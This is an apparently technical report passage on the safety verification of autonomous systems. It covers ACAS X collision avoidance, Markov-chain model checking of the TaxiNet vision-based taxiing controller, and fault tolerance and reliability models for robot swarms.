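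A variant of the method runs two simulators in parallel, each with a different avoidance system, and rewards the search when one system fails and the other does not. This could reveal encounters that a new version handles worse than an old one, even if the new version is better on average. It suits the tuning problem because an average such as the risk ratio can hide encounters like the one with ten reversals.

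Stress testing could also find harmful interactions that nobody had thought of, provided that the simulator can produce them and the tester has defined the unwanted event. A search for near collisions would miss the livelock, because the drones stay more than a kilometre apart. To find it, the tester would have to count failing to arrive as an unwanted event.

### Into service alongside TCAS

The developers of ACAS Xa tested it in flight with 279 scripted encounters. Nine months of airline-style operations then showed that the traffic advisories and the tracking software needed adjustment. By October 2025, when Katz and colleagues published their review, international standards and FAA equipment approval rules for ACAS Xa were in place, but US rules still required TCAS on large aircraft.

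A version for helicopters, ACAS Xr, was not yet available. Katz and colleagues see a need for it because a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025 even though TCAS worked as intended.

TCAS will stay in use long after ACAS X arrives, so one aircraft in an encounter may get its advice from TCAS's hand-written rules and the other from ACAS X's computed table. The two systems coordinate through the same messages, but they alert at different times and in different situations. Stroeve's 2023 simulations covered only pairs with the same system on both aircraft.

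## An aircraft steered on the taxiway by a neural network

ACAS X works from distances and altitudes, and its designers could describe the errors in these measurements with fairly simple distributions. Errors in reading a camera image are harder to describe because they depend on light, weather and whatever else is in the picture. This problem arises in an experimental Boeing system that uses a neural network called TaxiNet to help keep an aircraft near the centre line of a taxiway.

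A camera photographs the taxiway, and TaxiNet estimates from the picture how far the aircraft is from the centre line and at what angle it points. A controller then chooses a steering command, the aircraft moves, and the camera takes the next picture from the new position. On test images, TaxiNet's estimates are off by 1.2 metres and 7.9 degrees on average. These figures describe the network alone. When the network is steering the aircraft, a wrong estimate leads to a wrong turn, which changes the next picture, so two networks with the same average error could steer the aircraft very differently.

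### From test images to transition probabilities

In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replaced the camera and the network in their model with a table of probabilities. They divided the taxiway into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading into left, straight and right, which gives 15 states. The aircraft fails if it strays more than 8 metres from the centre line, which counts as leaving the taxiway, or if its heading is more than 35 degrees off that line.

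The probabilities come from a confusion matrix, which counts how often the network reads each true value as each possible value. For heading, 11,108 test images gave these counts:

| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 4,748 | 2,139 | 148 | 7,035 |
| Left | 91 | 2,010 | 0 | 2,101 |
| Right | 744 | 211 | 1,017 | 1,972 |

Dividing each count by its row total turns the matrix into transition probabilities. When the aircraft points straight ahead, TaxiNet reads its heading as:

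- straight with probability 4,748 ÷ 7,035 = 0.675
- left with probability 2,139 ÷ 7,035 = 0.304
- right with probability 148 ÷ 7,035 = 0.021

A second matrix does the same for the five bands. The model treats errors in distance and heading as independent. A joint matrix for all 15 states would remove this simplification.

The controller and the aircraft follow fixed rules. The controller turns the aircraft towards the centre line, or straightens it if it is already on the line. A right turn from the centre line puts the aircraft one band to the right, pointing right. Combining these rules with the two matrices gives a Markov chain. For example, an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead should hold its course, but in the model it does so with probability only 0.61. It turns right with probability 0.27, nearly always because TaxiNet has classified a straight heading as left, and left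 with probability 0.12.

The table stays the same size however large the network is, and an engineer can build it without access to the network's internals. Developers usually compute confusion matrices anyway.

### Working backwards from the edge of the taxiway

Probabilistic model checking, which researchers also applied to ACAS X, computes the probability that such a model satisfies a property written in a formal notation. Here the property is that the aircraft eventually leaves the taxiway. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) traces the method to work on randomised algorithms in the 1980s. The best-known general tools are PRISM, which Păsăreanu and colleagues used, and Storm.

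For a fixed number of moves, the calculation resembles the one behind the ACAS X tables, but without a choice of action. Let pₙ(s) be the probability of leaving the taxiway within n moves from state s. Then

pₙ(s) = Σ P(s, s′) × pₙ₋₁(s′)

where P(s, s′) is the probability of moving from s to s′. The value is always 1 once the aircraft has left the taxiway, and p₀ is 0 everywhere else. The model checker fills in the values for one move, then two, and so on.

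From the centre line, the aircraft needs at least three moves to leave the taxiway. The main route goes to the right, and its probability builds up like this:

- From the far right band, pointing right, the aircraft leaves on the next move if TaxiNet's errors make the controller hold its course. The probability is 0.172.
- From one band right of centre, pointing right, the aircraft first has to reach the far right band. The probability for both moves is 0.199 × 0.172 = 0.034.
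- From the centre line, pointing straight ahead, it first has to turn right by mistake. The probability for all three moves is 0.266 × 0.034 = 0.0091.

The corresponding route to the left has a probability of about 0.00006, so over 99 per cent of the risk is on the right. TaxiNet classifies a left heading correctly 96 per cent of the time but a right heading only 52 per cent. Its most common error on a straight heading therefore sends the aircraft to the right, where it is less likely to classify the heading correctly. Păsăreanu and colleagues suggest that the camera's position may explain the difference between left and right.

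An analyst could not infer this drift from the network's overall heading accuracy of 70 per cent. The drift arises from the network's errors, the controller's rule and the aircraft's motion together, so it fits the report's definition of emergent behaviour, even though misreading a picture is also an ordinary component error. Unlike the aircraft encounters in the TCAS studies, this loop contains no people whose reactions the analyst has to guess.

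For a horizon setting of 30 steps, PRISM finished the calculation in less than a tenth of a second on a laptop. Much larger models can be analysed if they are regular enough. Kwiatkowska and colleagues mention an analysis of the Bluetooth protocol with more than ten billion states.

### Rejecting doubtful images

Păsăreanu and colleagues also modelled a run-time guard, which checks each image before the system uses the estimate. They extracted the guard's rules from TaxiNet's internal activity on a separate set of 5,554 images. Each rule describes a pattern that accompanied errors of more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. If an image matches one of the selected rules, the system rejects it and takes another. After ten rejections in a row, it aborts or goes into a safe mode.

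Of the 11,108 test images, 9,125 passed. On these, accuracy rose from 62 to 66 per cent for distance and from 70 to 76 per cent for heading. The guard lowered both failure probabilities throughout the range of horizons that the group plotted. Multiplying out the published matrices for three moves gives:

| Failure within three moves | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves the taxiway | 0.91% | 0.40% |
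| Turns more than 35 degrees | 1.71% | 0.76% |

A gain of a few percentage points in accuracy thus more than halves the risk, because the aircraft leaves the taxiway only after several errors in succession and the guard makes each error less likely. However, the model omits one drawback of the guard. It assumes that the aircraft stays still while the system retakes a picture, whereas a real aircraft would keep rolling.

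### A formula instead of a number

These probabilities are estimates from a limited number of images. One way to study the effect of errors in them is to use a parametric Markov chain, in which symbols replace some or all of the numbers. The model checker then returns a formula. With x for the probability that TaxiNet reads a straight heading as left, the chance of leaving the taxiway within three moves is approximately

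P ≈ 0.0288x + 0.0004

which gives 0.0091 for x = 0.304. Halving x would nearly halve the risk. Kwiatkowska and colleagues describe this use of parametric models as a form of sensitivity analysis, and the derivative, 0.0288, is the ordinary local measure. The formula also holds far from the starting value.

Sensitivity analysis does not show how far x is likely to be from its true value, so Păsăreanu and colleagues used a tool called FACT to estimate this uncertainty. FACT takes the formula and the counts in the confusion matrix and calculates a confidence interval for each unknown probability. It then searches those intervals for the lowest and highest possible values of P, which give a confidence interval for P.

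A simplified calculation, which varies one probability at a time and lowers the chance of a correct reading to match, shows how the two approaches differ:

| TaxiNet's error | Probability | Images in row | 95% interval | Derivative of P | Effect of interval on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads straight heading as left | 0.304 | 7,035 | ±0.011 | 0.029 | ±0.0003 |
| Reads right heading as left | 0.107 | 1,972 | ±0.014 | 0.070 | ±0.0010 |
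| Reads far right band as centre | 0.240 | 629 | ±0.033 | 0.014 | ±0.0005 |

The last error has the smallest derivative but contributes more uncertainty than the first, because its estimate comes from only 629 images. Adding images of an aircraft pointing right would be the best way to narrow the interval for P. To lower P itself, an engineer would look at which errors the network could realistically avoid.

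FACT is much slower than PRISM. Within a two-hour limit, it could handle a horizon setting of at most four steps, which allows three moves, and only after the group removed transitions that never occurred in the data. Removing them hardly changed the interval in the one comparison the group could complete. However, an error that never occurred in the data may still be possible. TaxiNet never placed an aircraft from the far left band on the right of the line, but with 398 images from that band, the true rate of this error could still be up to about 0.75 per cent.

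### Errors that come in runs

Păsăreanu and colleagues state that the confidence intervals are valid only if the test images are independent samples from the distribution the system will meet in service, and if that distribution does not change over time. The chain also draws a new error at every step, based only on the current state. But an aircraft that taxis at dusk takes all its pictures in similar light, so its errors may be correlated from one step to the next even when the state is taken into account.

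Suppose a network makes errors at an average rate of 0.1. Half of all runs take place in bright light, where the rate is 0, and the other half in the dark, where it is 0.2. The probability of three errors in a row is then:

- If errors are independent from step to step: 0.1³ = 0.001
- If the light stays the same throughout a run: ½ × 0³ + ½ × 0.2³ = 0.004

The average error rate is the same, but the second figure is four times as high. For five errors in a row, it would be 16 times as high. This matters for TaxiNet because the aircraft can leave the taxiway only after several errors.

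This problem is even worse for repeated pictures. In the model, a picture fails the guard's check with probability 0.179, so the chance of ten failures in a row is 0.179¹⁰, or about three in a hundred million. But ten pictures taken moments apart show nearly the same scene. If one picture in ten were taken in conditions where the check fails nine times out of ten, the probability of ten failures in a row would be at least 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 3.5 per cent, which is about a million times as high. The paper's finding that the system almost never aborts therefore depends heavily on the assumption that failures are independent.

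A Markov chain can represent lasting darkness if light is part of its state. In the example above, a chain with the states "bright" and "dark" gives the correct figure of 0.004. To build such a chain, the analyst needs to know that light is the variable to add and needs enough labelled pictures of both bright and dark conditions.

### One matrix for bright light and one for dark

In *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025) split Boeing's images into bright and dark ones and found that TaxiNet reads the heading correctly in 91 per cent of the bright images but only 54 per cent of the dark ones.

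The split also shows a weakness in the confidence intervals. Among bright images of an aircraft on the line and pointing straight ahead, TaxiNet read 964 correctly and 44 as pointing left. Among dark ones, it read 499 correctly and 621 as pointing left. Pooling all the images gave a rate of 0.304 for reading them as pointing left, with an interval of about 0.29 to 0.32, which contains neither the rate for bright images nor the rate for dark ones. More images would have narrowed the interval without fixing this.

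Watson and colleagues define a scenario as one kind of light for a fixed number of steps, here 20. A model checker summarises each scenario once. The summary lists, for every starting state, the probability of failure (b) and the probability of ending in each of the other states (A). Two scenarios in a row then have the failure probabilities

b₁ + A₁b₂

because the aircraft either fails in the first scenario or survives it and starts the second from wherever it ended up. The table gives the worst-case probability of failure, of either kind, over 40 steps. It assumes at least a 90 per cent chance that the aircraft starts on the line and straight, and places the rest in the worst possible states.

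| Light in the two scenarios | Probability of failure |
|---|---|
| Bright, bright | 3.0% |
| Bright, dark | 32.3% |
| Dark, bright | 36.8% |
| Dark, dark | 55.1% |
| Pooled matrix throughout | 30.7% |

Much of the 3 per cent comes from allowing for a bad start. From a perfect start in bright light, the figures imply a failure probability of at most about 1 per cent, compared with at least 50 per cent in the dark.

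The pooled figure of 31 per cent is a fairly good average. The accuracies imply that about 43 per cent of the images were bright. If the same share of runs were bright throughout and the rest dark throughout, the average would be about 33 per cent. Lasting darkness makes consecutive errors more common, but it raises the average only slightly because an aircraft can fail only once, and more than half of the dark runs fail within 40 steps anyway. However, the pooled model does not show that almost all the danger is in the dark, when an operator could forbid the system to run.

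The order in which light and dark will follow each other is often unknown. For this case, Watson and colleagues give a proof rule. Suppose that some condition on the aircraft's likely position holds at the start of a scenario. If every kind of scenario then fails with probability at most ε and leaves the surviving aircraft satisfying the same condition, k scenarios in any order fail with probability at most

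1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

For bright scenarios alone, the rule holds with ε = 0.01, so ten scenarios (200 steps) have a failure probability of at most 9.6 per cent. For any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, the rule needs ε = 0.306, and the bound reaches 84 per cent after five scenarios. Both bounds are deliberately loose, and the second is too weak to support a safety case. It still covers every possible order of bright and dark scenarios, which no finite number of simulations could do.

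Someone has to identify the conditions in advance, and the method assumes that they switch abruptly. Watson and colleagues leave gradual changes, such as the fading light at dusk, to future work. They also advise taking the absolute probabilities "with a grain of salt", since the models are highly simplified.

### Checking whether the model still fits

Even a good set of scenarios may not match the airport where the system is used. A systematic difference between the images in service and the test images is called distribution shift. A model with separate error probabilities for each state can account for some shifts. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) points out that a new controller changes which states the aircraft visits but not how often the network errs in each state. New lighting or a new camera, however, changes the error probabilities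 themselves.

Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, propose a test for such changes before deployment. Their method has three steps:

1. From the original data, they build an interval Markov model, in which each transition has a range of probabilities instead of a single value.
2. A model checker finds the lowest probability of success that any values within the ranges allow.
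3. From data in the new environment, they work out which error probabilities are now plausible, using Bayesian statistics. The share of these that fall within the original ranges is the validity confidence for that state.

The resulting guarantee covers both how safe the system is if the model applies and how likely the model is to apply. This is more transparent than giving a single safety figure without stating that it assumes the model applies.

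They did not test the method on TaxiNet. One of their two cases is a simulated agent that has to reach a goal 10 units away in each direction, using noisy estimates of the goal's position. Under the model, the agent had a guaranteed 69 per cent chance of success from the starting corner. In four new data sets from an unchanged environment, the agent always succeeded, and the validity confidence was between 0.65 and 0.78. In ten environments with a constant error of 2.45 to 3 units added to the estimates, the agent succeeded in at most 50 per cent of runs, and the validity confidence was always zero.

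This seemingly perfect separation came from an easy test. Peper and colleagues left out shifts smaller than 2.45 because they could not establish whether the model still applied there. In the cases they kept, the agent failed so often that counting failures would have been enough. Such a check is most useful for smaller shifts, which raise the risk before anyone sees an accident.

Their summary figure, the median validity confidence across all states, is also a weak point. They chose the median because states with little data would drag down the minimum. However, most of the risk of leaving the taxiway passes through just two of the 15 states, in which the aircraft is pointing right and is either one band right of centre or far right. The network could become much worse in those two states without changing the median. Peper and colleagues suggest giving more attention to the states that matter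 most for the safety result, which would address this.

Intervals can also help while the aircraft is moving. Scarbro and Mangal use them in a shield, a program that blocks steering commands when their estimated risk, given all the observations so far, is too high. In 20-step TaxiNet simulations, 35.5 per cent of runs failed with a shield that used single-valued error probabilities. With intervals, 25.5 per cent failed, but the share of runs in which the shield blocked every command rose from 15.5 to 21.5 per cent. Each figure comes from 200 runs, so the drop in failures is only slightly larger than chance could explain.

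The interval shield's guarantee holds even if the error probabilities change at every step, as long as they stay within their intervals. It covers a long dark stretch only if the intervals contain the error rates in the dark, and intervals estimated from pooled images do not contain them. The guarantee also weakens quickly with time. If each step is safe with a probability of at least 95 per cent, the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 20 steps is only 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent.

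### What the 15 states leave out

The division into states also introduces errors. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, object that the 2023 analysis accounts for the limited number of images but not for the mismatch between discrete states and a continuous world. The analysis assigns the same error rate to all positions within a band, although the network may do much worse at one edge of the band than at the other. Their method, which they tested on automatic emergency braking, estimates how performance changes within each state and widens the intervals accordingly.

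The aircraft's motion has the same problem. Any heading within about 11.7 degrees of the centre line counts as straight, and in the model an aircraft that points straight and holds its course stays in its band for ever. A real aircraft pointing 10 degrees to one side would cross a whole band in about 18 metres. The model therefore leaves out slow drift, which is arguably the most natural way to leave a taxiway. Finer states would help, but they need more images for each state. They can also change the answer drastically. In Peper and colleagues' simulated task, the guaranteed chance of success was 4 per cent with square tiles 1 unit wide, 70 per cent with tiles of 0.75 and 99.98 per cent with tiles of 0.5. (The last figure is hard to square with the 69 per cent that they report elsewhere for the same tile size.)

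*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) instead keeps the state continuous and replaces the camera with a model that generates images. The image model has adjustable settings for physical conditions such as lighting, and a verification program tries to prove that the system is safe for every combination of settings within a given range. Errors need not be independent, because the proof covers every sequence of conditions, including darkness throughout. On an emergency braking task with colour images, the program classified over 80 per cent of the starting states as safe or unsafe. For aircraft taxiing, the group has so far tested only the realism of the generated images. The proof holds for the real system only to the extent that the image model is faithful. It also gives no probability, so a rare failure counts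 as much as a common one.

The Markov chain's most useful result is probably the route to the right, rather than the 0.91 per cent figure for it. Watson and colleagues' matrices suggest that this route, too, depends on the light. In bright images of an aircraft on the line, TaxiNet rarely confused straight with left or right, at about the same rate for each, and it nearly always recognised a right heading. In dark images, it often read straight as left and missed most right headings. Before the system steers any aircraft, an engineer could check this by placing one to the right of the line, pointing right, in poor light, and recording TaxiNet's output.

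## Ten robots moving together toward a light

A robot swarm is a group of simple, usually identical robots with no leader, each reacting only to what is near it. Researchers have often assumed that swarms cope well with failures, because losing one of many robots should hardly matter. In *Towards the Application of Swarm Intelligence in Safety Critical Systems*, Winfield, Harper and Nembrini wrote that fault tolerance comes "for free" with this design and mentioned air traffic control as a distant possible use. Winfield and Bjerknes later tested the assumption with ten real robots at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory.

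### A direction that no robot knows

The robots in Bjerknes and Winfield, in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, are e-pucks, small wheeled machines with eight infrared sensors around the body. Their task is to reach an infrared beacon. The experimenters deliberately let each robot know only one thing about the beacon, which is whether its light reaches the robot. A robot standing behind another is in shadow. Each robot follows four rules:

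- Drive straight ahead by default.
- Turn away if another robot comes too close.
- After 2.5 seconds without such a turn, head for the middle of the group, judged by which sensors pick up the other robots' flashing infrared lights.
- While lit by the beacon, keep a slightly larger distance from other robots than while in shadow.

The last rule produces the movement. Suppose a lit robot is at the front of the group, with a shadowed robot just behind it. At a certain distance, the gap is small enough to make the front robot turn away, towards the light, but not small enough to make the robot behind turn, so it keeps coming. The third rule stops the group from breaking up. Repeated many times, these small differences move ten robots towards the beacon at about 12 centimetres a minute.

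In the trials, the group needed at least five robots to move together toward the light. The movement is therefore emergent. Here it is also the intended function, so the failure to worry about is losing it.

### Five out of ten

If the group needs five robots and has ten, it has five to spare. Reliability engineers call this a k-out-of-N system, meaning that at least k of its N parts must work. (The computer that needed two of its three memory units was a small example.) If each robot still works at time t with probability p, the probability that the group can still move is

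R = Σ C(N, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ

summed over i from k to N, where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. For p, Bjerknes and Winfield used a constant failure rate with a mean time to failure of 480 minutes. The figure comes from earlier records of 13 robots from three manufacturers over two years. After 100 minutes:

- One given robot still works: p = e^(−100/480) = 0.812
- All of a group of five still work: 0.812⁵ = 0.353
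- At least five of a group of ten still work: R = 0.995

The five spare robots make an otherwise likely failure very unlikely. The advantage doesn't last, since R falls to 0.92 after 200 minutes and 0.71 after 300, but by this formula adding robots always raises R as long as k stays at five.

The formula assumes that the robots fail independently, so it overestimates the swarm's reliability if they share a weakness, such as the e-puck's battery connector. The model also assumes that a broken robot has no effect on the working ones, and this assumption turned out to matter more.

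### The least harmful failure is the most complete

*Safety in Numbers* (Winfield and Nembrini, 2005) had already given reason to doubt it. The paper reported a failure mode and effects analysis of a closely related swarm that stays together by radio. In this method, which works in the opposite direction to a fault tree, the analyst lists the ways a part can fail and works out how each failure affects the whole.

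The analysis covered six faults, from failed motors to a total loss of power, and the effect of each on five group behaviours. Of the 30 combinations, 15 had no effect, nine had a minor one and six had a serious one. In all six serious cases, a robot stops moving but continues to communicate. The other robots treat it as a member of the group and stay near it, so it holds them back. A robot that loses all power is the least harmful, because the others drive around it.

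This took no experiment, only a short list of parts and a clear idea of the rules. It was possible because the robots are so simple. But the list could not show how strong the anchor would be. Winfield and Nembrini tried a model in which any single motor failure stops the group:

R = (1 − p₁)ᴺ − p₆ᴺ

where p₁ is the probability that a robot's motors fail and p₆ the probability that it fails completely. With p₁ = 0.001 and p₆ = 0.1, the best group size is three or four, too small to produce the behaviour at all. They attached a "health warning" to the finding, reasonably enough, since simulations had suggested that a group could sometimes pull free.

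### What happened in the arena

Bjerknes and Winfield deliberately made robots fail and measured what they call the self-repair time, which runs from the failure until the last of the moving robots escapes the failed one's influence. The group leaves the failed robot behind rather than repairing it. Each row of the table comes from ten runs with ten robots.

| Failure | Mean self-repair time | Standard deviation |
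|---|---|---|
| Baseline: time to pass a robot that causes no delay | 328 s | 174 s |
| One robot completely dead | 387 s | 132 s |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 s | 172 s |
| One robot with only its motors failed | 879 s | 417 s |
| Two robots with only their motors failed | 1,279 s | Only six of ten runs reached the beacon |

A robot that fails completely delays the group by about a minute, but one that loses only its motors delays it by about nine. That robot keeps flashing its infrared light, so the others include it in their estimate of the group's centre and keep turning back towards it.

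With two such robots, the group failed in four runs out of ten, although eight robots were fully working and the first model requires only five. Even in the six successful runs, up to three healthy robots stayed behind with the two broken ones, which left as few as five, the minimum. The analysis of failure modes had predicted that broken robots could anchor the group, but only the trials showed how long the anchoring lasts, that the group can survive one broken robot but often not two, and that healthy robots can be trapped as well.

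Ten runs give only a rough estimate. Six successes out of ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. When one robot's motors failed, the group escaped in all ten runs, but that doesn't rule out a true rate of 70 per cent.

### Putting the anchor into the model

To include these results, Bjerknes and Winfield kept the k-out-of-N formula and changed two of its inputs.

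The first is k, which they set at 0.9N, meaning that 90 per cent of the robots had to work, because the group always escaped from one motor failure among ten robots but not from two.

The other is the length of time over which failures count. If too many robots fail before the group has escaped from the first, it stops for good. Earlier work on the same swarm had found that its speed falls with size, as C/√N. Its diameter grows as D√N, and on average the group has to move half a diameter to leave a failed robot behind. C and D are constants. The self-repair time is therefore

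(D√N / 2) ÷ (C / √N) = (D / 2C) × N

which is proportional to the number of robots. Ten robots took 879 seconds, so the model uses 87.9N seconds.

For ten robots, at least nine must survive for 879 seconds, or 14.65 minutes. Each does so with probability e^(−14.65/480) = 0.970, which gives

R = 0.970¹⁰ + 10 × 0.970⁹ × 0.030 ≈ 0.97

The same calculation gives a reliability of 0.89 for 20 robots and 0.51 for 40. Larger groups are less reliable, although redundancy might be expected to make them more so. Raising the mean time to failure from eight hours to 24 increases the group size at which reliability is about 0.9 from 20 robots to 70, but reliability still declines as the group grows.

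Reliability declines because self-repair takes longer in larger groups. Once the group has about 35 robots, more than a tenth of them will fail, on average, in the time it takes to leave one failed robot behind. Requiring 90 per cent of the robots to work is strict, but it doesn't by itself make larger groups less reliable. If the self-repair time stayed at 879 seconds, 40 robots would have a reliability of 0.99, better than ten, because the share of robots that fail varies less in a large group.

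These figures also measure something different from the earlier 0.995, which was the probability of still being able to move after 100 minutes. The 0.97 is for one escape lasting about 15 minutes, and the 0.51 is for one lasting almost an hour. A long journey could involve several escapes.

### How far the result carries

Bjerknes and Winfield say that their estimate of k may not hold for larger groups, since all their evidence comes from ten robots. The model also assumes that the whole self-repair time grows in proportion to group size, but the derivation covers only the time needed to drive past a failed robot, which is 328 seconds in the baseline. The other 551 seconds come from the anchor, and nobody measured how they change with group size. A larger group might pull harder against one stationary robot, or it might have more members for that robot to hold.

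Changing one assumption at a time shows how much depends on each:

| Robots | Published model | Only 80% must work | Delay from the anchor stays at 551 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 40 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| 100 | Practically 0 | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Reliability falls as the number of robots grows in every column, so that result is fairly secure within this model. The size at which the trouble starts is uncertain, because 40 robots could be very unreliable or quite dependable depending on the column. Trials with 20 robots would have helped to decide between the columns.

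The model also treats every failure as the worst kind, which leaves a robot stationary and signalling. The eight-hour figure covers all breakdowns, but only some of them have this effect. If one in four did, the group size at which a tenth of the robots fail during one escape would rise from about 35 to about 140.

The worst kind of failure may be common, though. In *An Immune-Inspired Swarm Aggregation Algorithm for Self-Healing Swarm Robotic Systems*, Timmis, Ismail and colleagues (2016) let four e-pucks run until their batteries could no longer turn the wheels. The robots' lights kept signalling for another 26 to 30 minutes. A robot with a flat battery therefore acts as an anchor before it fails completely, for about twice as long as a ten-robot group takes to escape on average.

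In simulations by the same researchers, who include Bjerknes and Winfield, ten robots reached the beacon despite two failures and stopped only when three failed at once. An analyst relying on the simulations, rather than on the more cautious estimate from the ten real robots, would have set k at 80 per cent and concluded that 40 robots were safe enough.

The assumption about speed has less support elsewhere. *Do We Run Large-scale Multi-Robot Systems on the Edge?* (Kuckling, Luckey and colleagues, 2023) reports simulations of a similar light-seeking swarm with between 2 and 40 robots, run 800 times at each size. The swarm's speed rose with size until about 15 robots, whereas Bjerknes and Winfield's formula has it falling from five upwards. The two swarms did not follow identical rules, and the simulated arena had a fixed size, so it became more crowded as robots were added. Even so, a formula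 relating speed to size in one swarm may not apply to another.

With about 15 or more robots, the simulated runs divided into two groups. The swarm moved well in some runs, but in others the robots constantly dodged one another and hardly advanced, even though none had failed. An average over all the runs would have hidden this division. So would a k-out-of-N model, in which a group with every robot working has a reliability of exactly 1. Kuckling and colleagues found the same division in a simulated warehouse, and they warn that a system tuned for the highest performance may be close to the point of collapse.

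Bjerknes and Winfield argue that the k-out-of-N model suits any task that requires several robots to interact rather than work alone. They expect reliability to fall as a swarm grows wherever failures can outpace recovery. They add that one counterexample is enough to refute the general claim that swarms are robust and can grow without limit. That is correct, but it is a weaker claim than that large swarms are unreliable.

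### Finding the robot that holds the others back

*Bugs with Features* (2025) describes anchoring as a danger in models of collective motion generally, because most of them treat every robot in view as healthy. It proposes that robots watch their neighbours with cameras and mark one as faulty if it moves more slowly than expected, so the faulty robot doesn't have to report its own condition. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (2025) addresses faults that come and go by giving the swarm a more predictable communication network, in which these faults are easier to spot.

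Designers also need to know how many faulty robots a swarm can tolerate before they build it. According to the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018), Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a way to find the tolerable ratio of faulty to working robots. They inject faults into a formal model of a related swarm and check whether it still meets its specification. A result from this method could replace the extrapolated value of k, provided the model includes the anchor.

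Once the group has identified an anchored robot, the simplest remedy is to switch it off. It then becomes a dead robot, and the group can pass it in about 387 seconds instead of 879. Since the group always escaped from two dead robots in ten, k can also drop to 0.8N. With these values, the formula gives 100 robots a reliability of about 0.99, compared with practically zero in the published model. Like the original, this calculation extrapolates a long way from ten robots, but it shows how much a simple design change might achieve.

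A dead robot can obstruct the others, especially where there is little room to go around it. O'Keeffe (2025), in *Anticipating Degradation*, simulated robots that gradually wear out while carrying items back to a base. In an arena with narrow corridors, robots that had been switched off could block the way completely. In open space, working robots spent longer near a broken one while steering around it, so they were more likely to break down beside it and enlarge the obstacle.

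O'Keeffe instead sends worn robots back for maintenance while they can still drive. With the same fault detector, this brought in at least 64 per cent more items than switching robots off where they stood. The exception was a group of five robots in the open, which relied on one another to find their way and did much worse. The method also needs a base within reach, and it can't help with a motor that fails without warning.

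Timmis and colleagues tried a way to repair robots during operation, modelled on how immune cells surround an infection. A robot with a low battery signals for help, enough neighbours to recharge it gather around it, and the rest treat the cluster as an obstacle. Simpler versions failed because a single helper ran out of energy or three helpers got in each other's way. The full version brought the simulated swarm to the beacon even when five of the ten robots had failed. The method works only for flat batteries, and only if robots can dock and transfer energy.

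All these remedies depend on picking out the right robot. The trials suggest this is hard because a healthy robot trapped beside a broken one also stops making progress. Cui (2026), in *Ratio-Based Signaling for Source-Victim Separation in Swarm Fault Detection*, has each robot compare its own stress level, calculated from its loss of performance, with the stress signals it receives from its neighbours. A robot that generates most of the total itself is probably the source of the trouble and isolates itself at a lower threshold, while one that receives most of it from neighbours is probably a victim.

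Cui simulated 120 robots, a quarter of them faulty:

| Method | Average task performance | Isolated robots that were really faulty |
|---|---|---|
| No detection | 13% | – |
| Neighbours vote on who is faulty | 2% | 28% |
| Each robot checks only itself | 21% | 32% |
| Ratio of internal to external stress | 72% | 90% |

Voting did worse than no detection because it removed so many healthy robots. The ratio is clearly better at telling faulty robots from healthy ones, but the simulation makes this easier than it might be in practice. Its faulty robots normally deteriorate briefly before they harm their neighbours. When Cui removed this delay in a group of 60, the share of isolated robots that were faulty fell from 95 to 57 per cent. Its sensors also had no noise. The harm to neighbours comes from a rule in the simulator that spreads damage to nearby robots, not from how the robots move, so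 the result doesn't show whether the method would free an anchored swarm.

Some recent fault-tolerance tests still concentrate on missing robots. In the foraging trials of *Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026), a failure reduces the number of robots available to explore and carry, and the learned controller reassigns the work among the others. This is useful, but it addresses the kind of failure that delayed the Bristol robots by about a minute. To test for an anchor, the experimenters would have to stop a robot's wheels and leave it signalling.

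## Foraging robots: a Markov model of what the group does

Robots can hold one another back even when none of them has failed. In foraging, robots search an area for objects and carry them to a collection point called the nest. Extra robots speed up the work at first but then get in each other's way. Winfield's *Foraging Robots* cites an experiment by Krieger and Billeter in which teams of three or six robots did better than a single robot, but teams of nine or twelve did less well. A Markov model with only a few states can reproduce this kind of group behaviour, provided that its transition probabilities depend on how many robots are doing each task.

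### From ten robots to a list of counts

Researchers describe each robot by a probabilistic state machine, which is a list of activities with a probability of switching from one to another at each time step. A basic version has five activities:

- searching for an object
- grabbing an object it has found, unless another robot gets there first
- depositing the object in the nest
- resting in the nest to save energy
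- avoiding another robot that has come too close

The joint chain for ten such robots records what each one is doing, so it has 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 states. For most questions, though, it doesn't matter whether robot 3 or robot 7 is resting. A chain that records only how many robots are in each activity has

C(10 + 5 − 1, 5 − 1) = C(14, 4) = 1,001

states. Computer scientists call this a counting abstraction. As with the two identical sensors, the symmetry that permits it is that swapping any two robots changes nothing about the group's future. All the robots run the same program, and their chances of switching may depend on the counts but never on which robot is which. For 100 robots, the joint chain has nearly 10⁷⁰ states and the counting chain about 4.6 million.

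Timers undo much of this gain. If a robot leaves each activity after at most 50 time steps, the model has to record how long the robot has been in its current activity, which turns five states into 250. For ten robots, there are then about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sets of counts.

A further simplification tracks only the expected number of robots in each activity. Lerman, Martinoli and Galstyan, in *A Review of Probabilistic Macroscopic Models for Swarm Robotic Systems*, borrow rate equations from physics and chemistry, where they describe the average behaviour of huge numbers of particles. They derive the equations from the diagram of one robot's program. Each box becomes a variable for the number of robots in that activity, and each arrow becomes a term that is subtracted from the equation for the activity robots leave and added to the equation for the one they enter.

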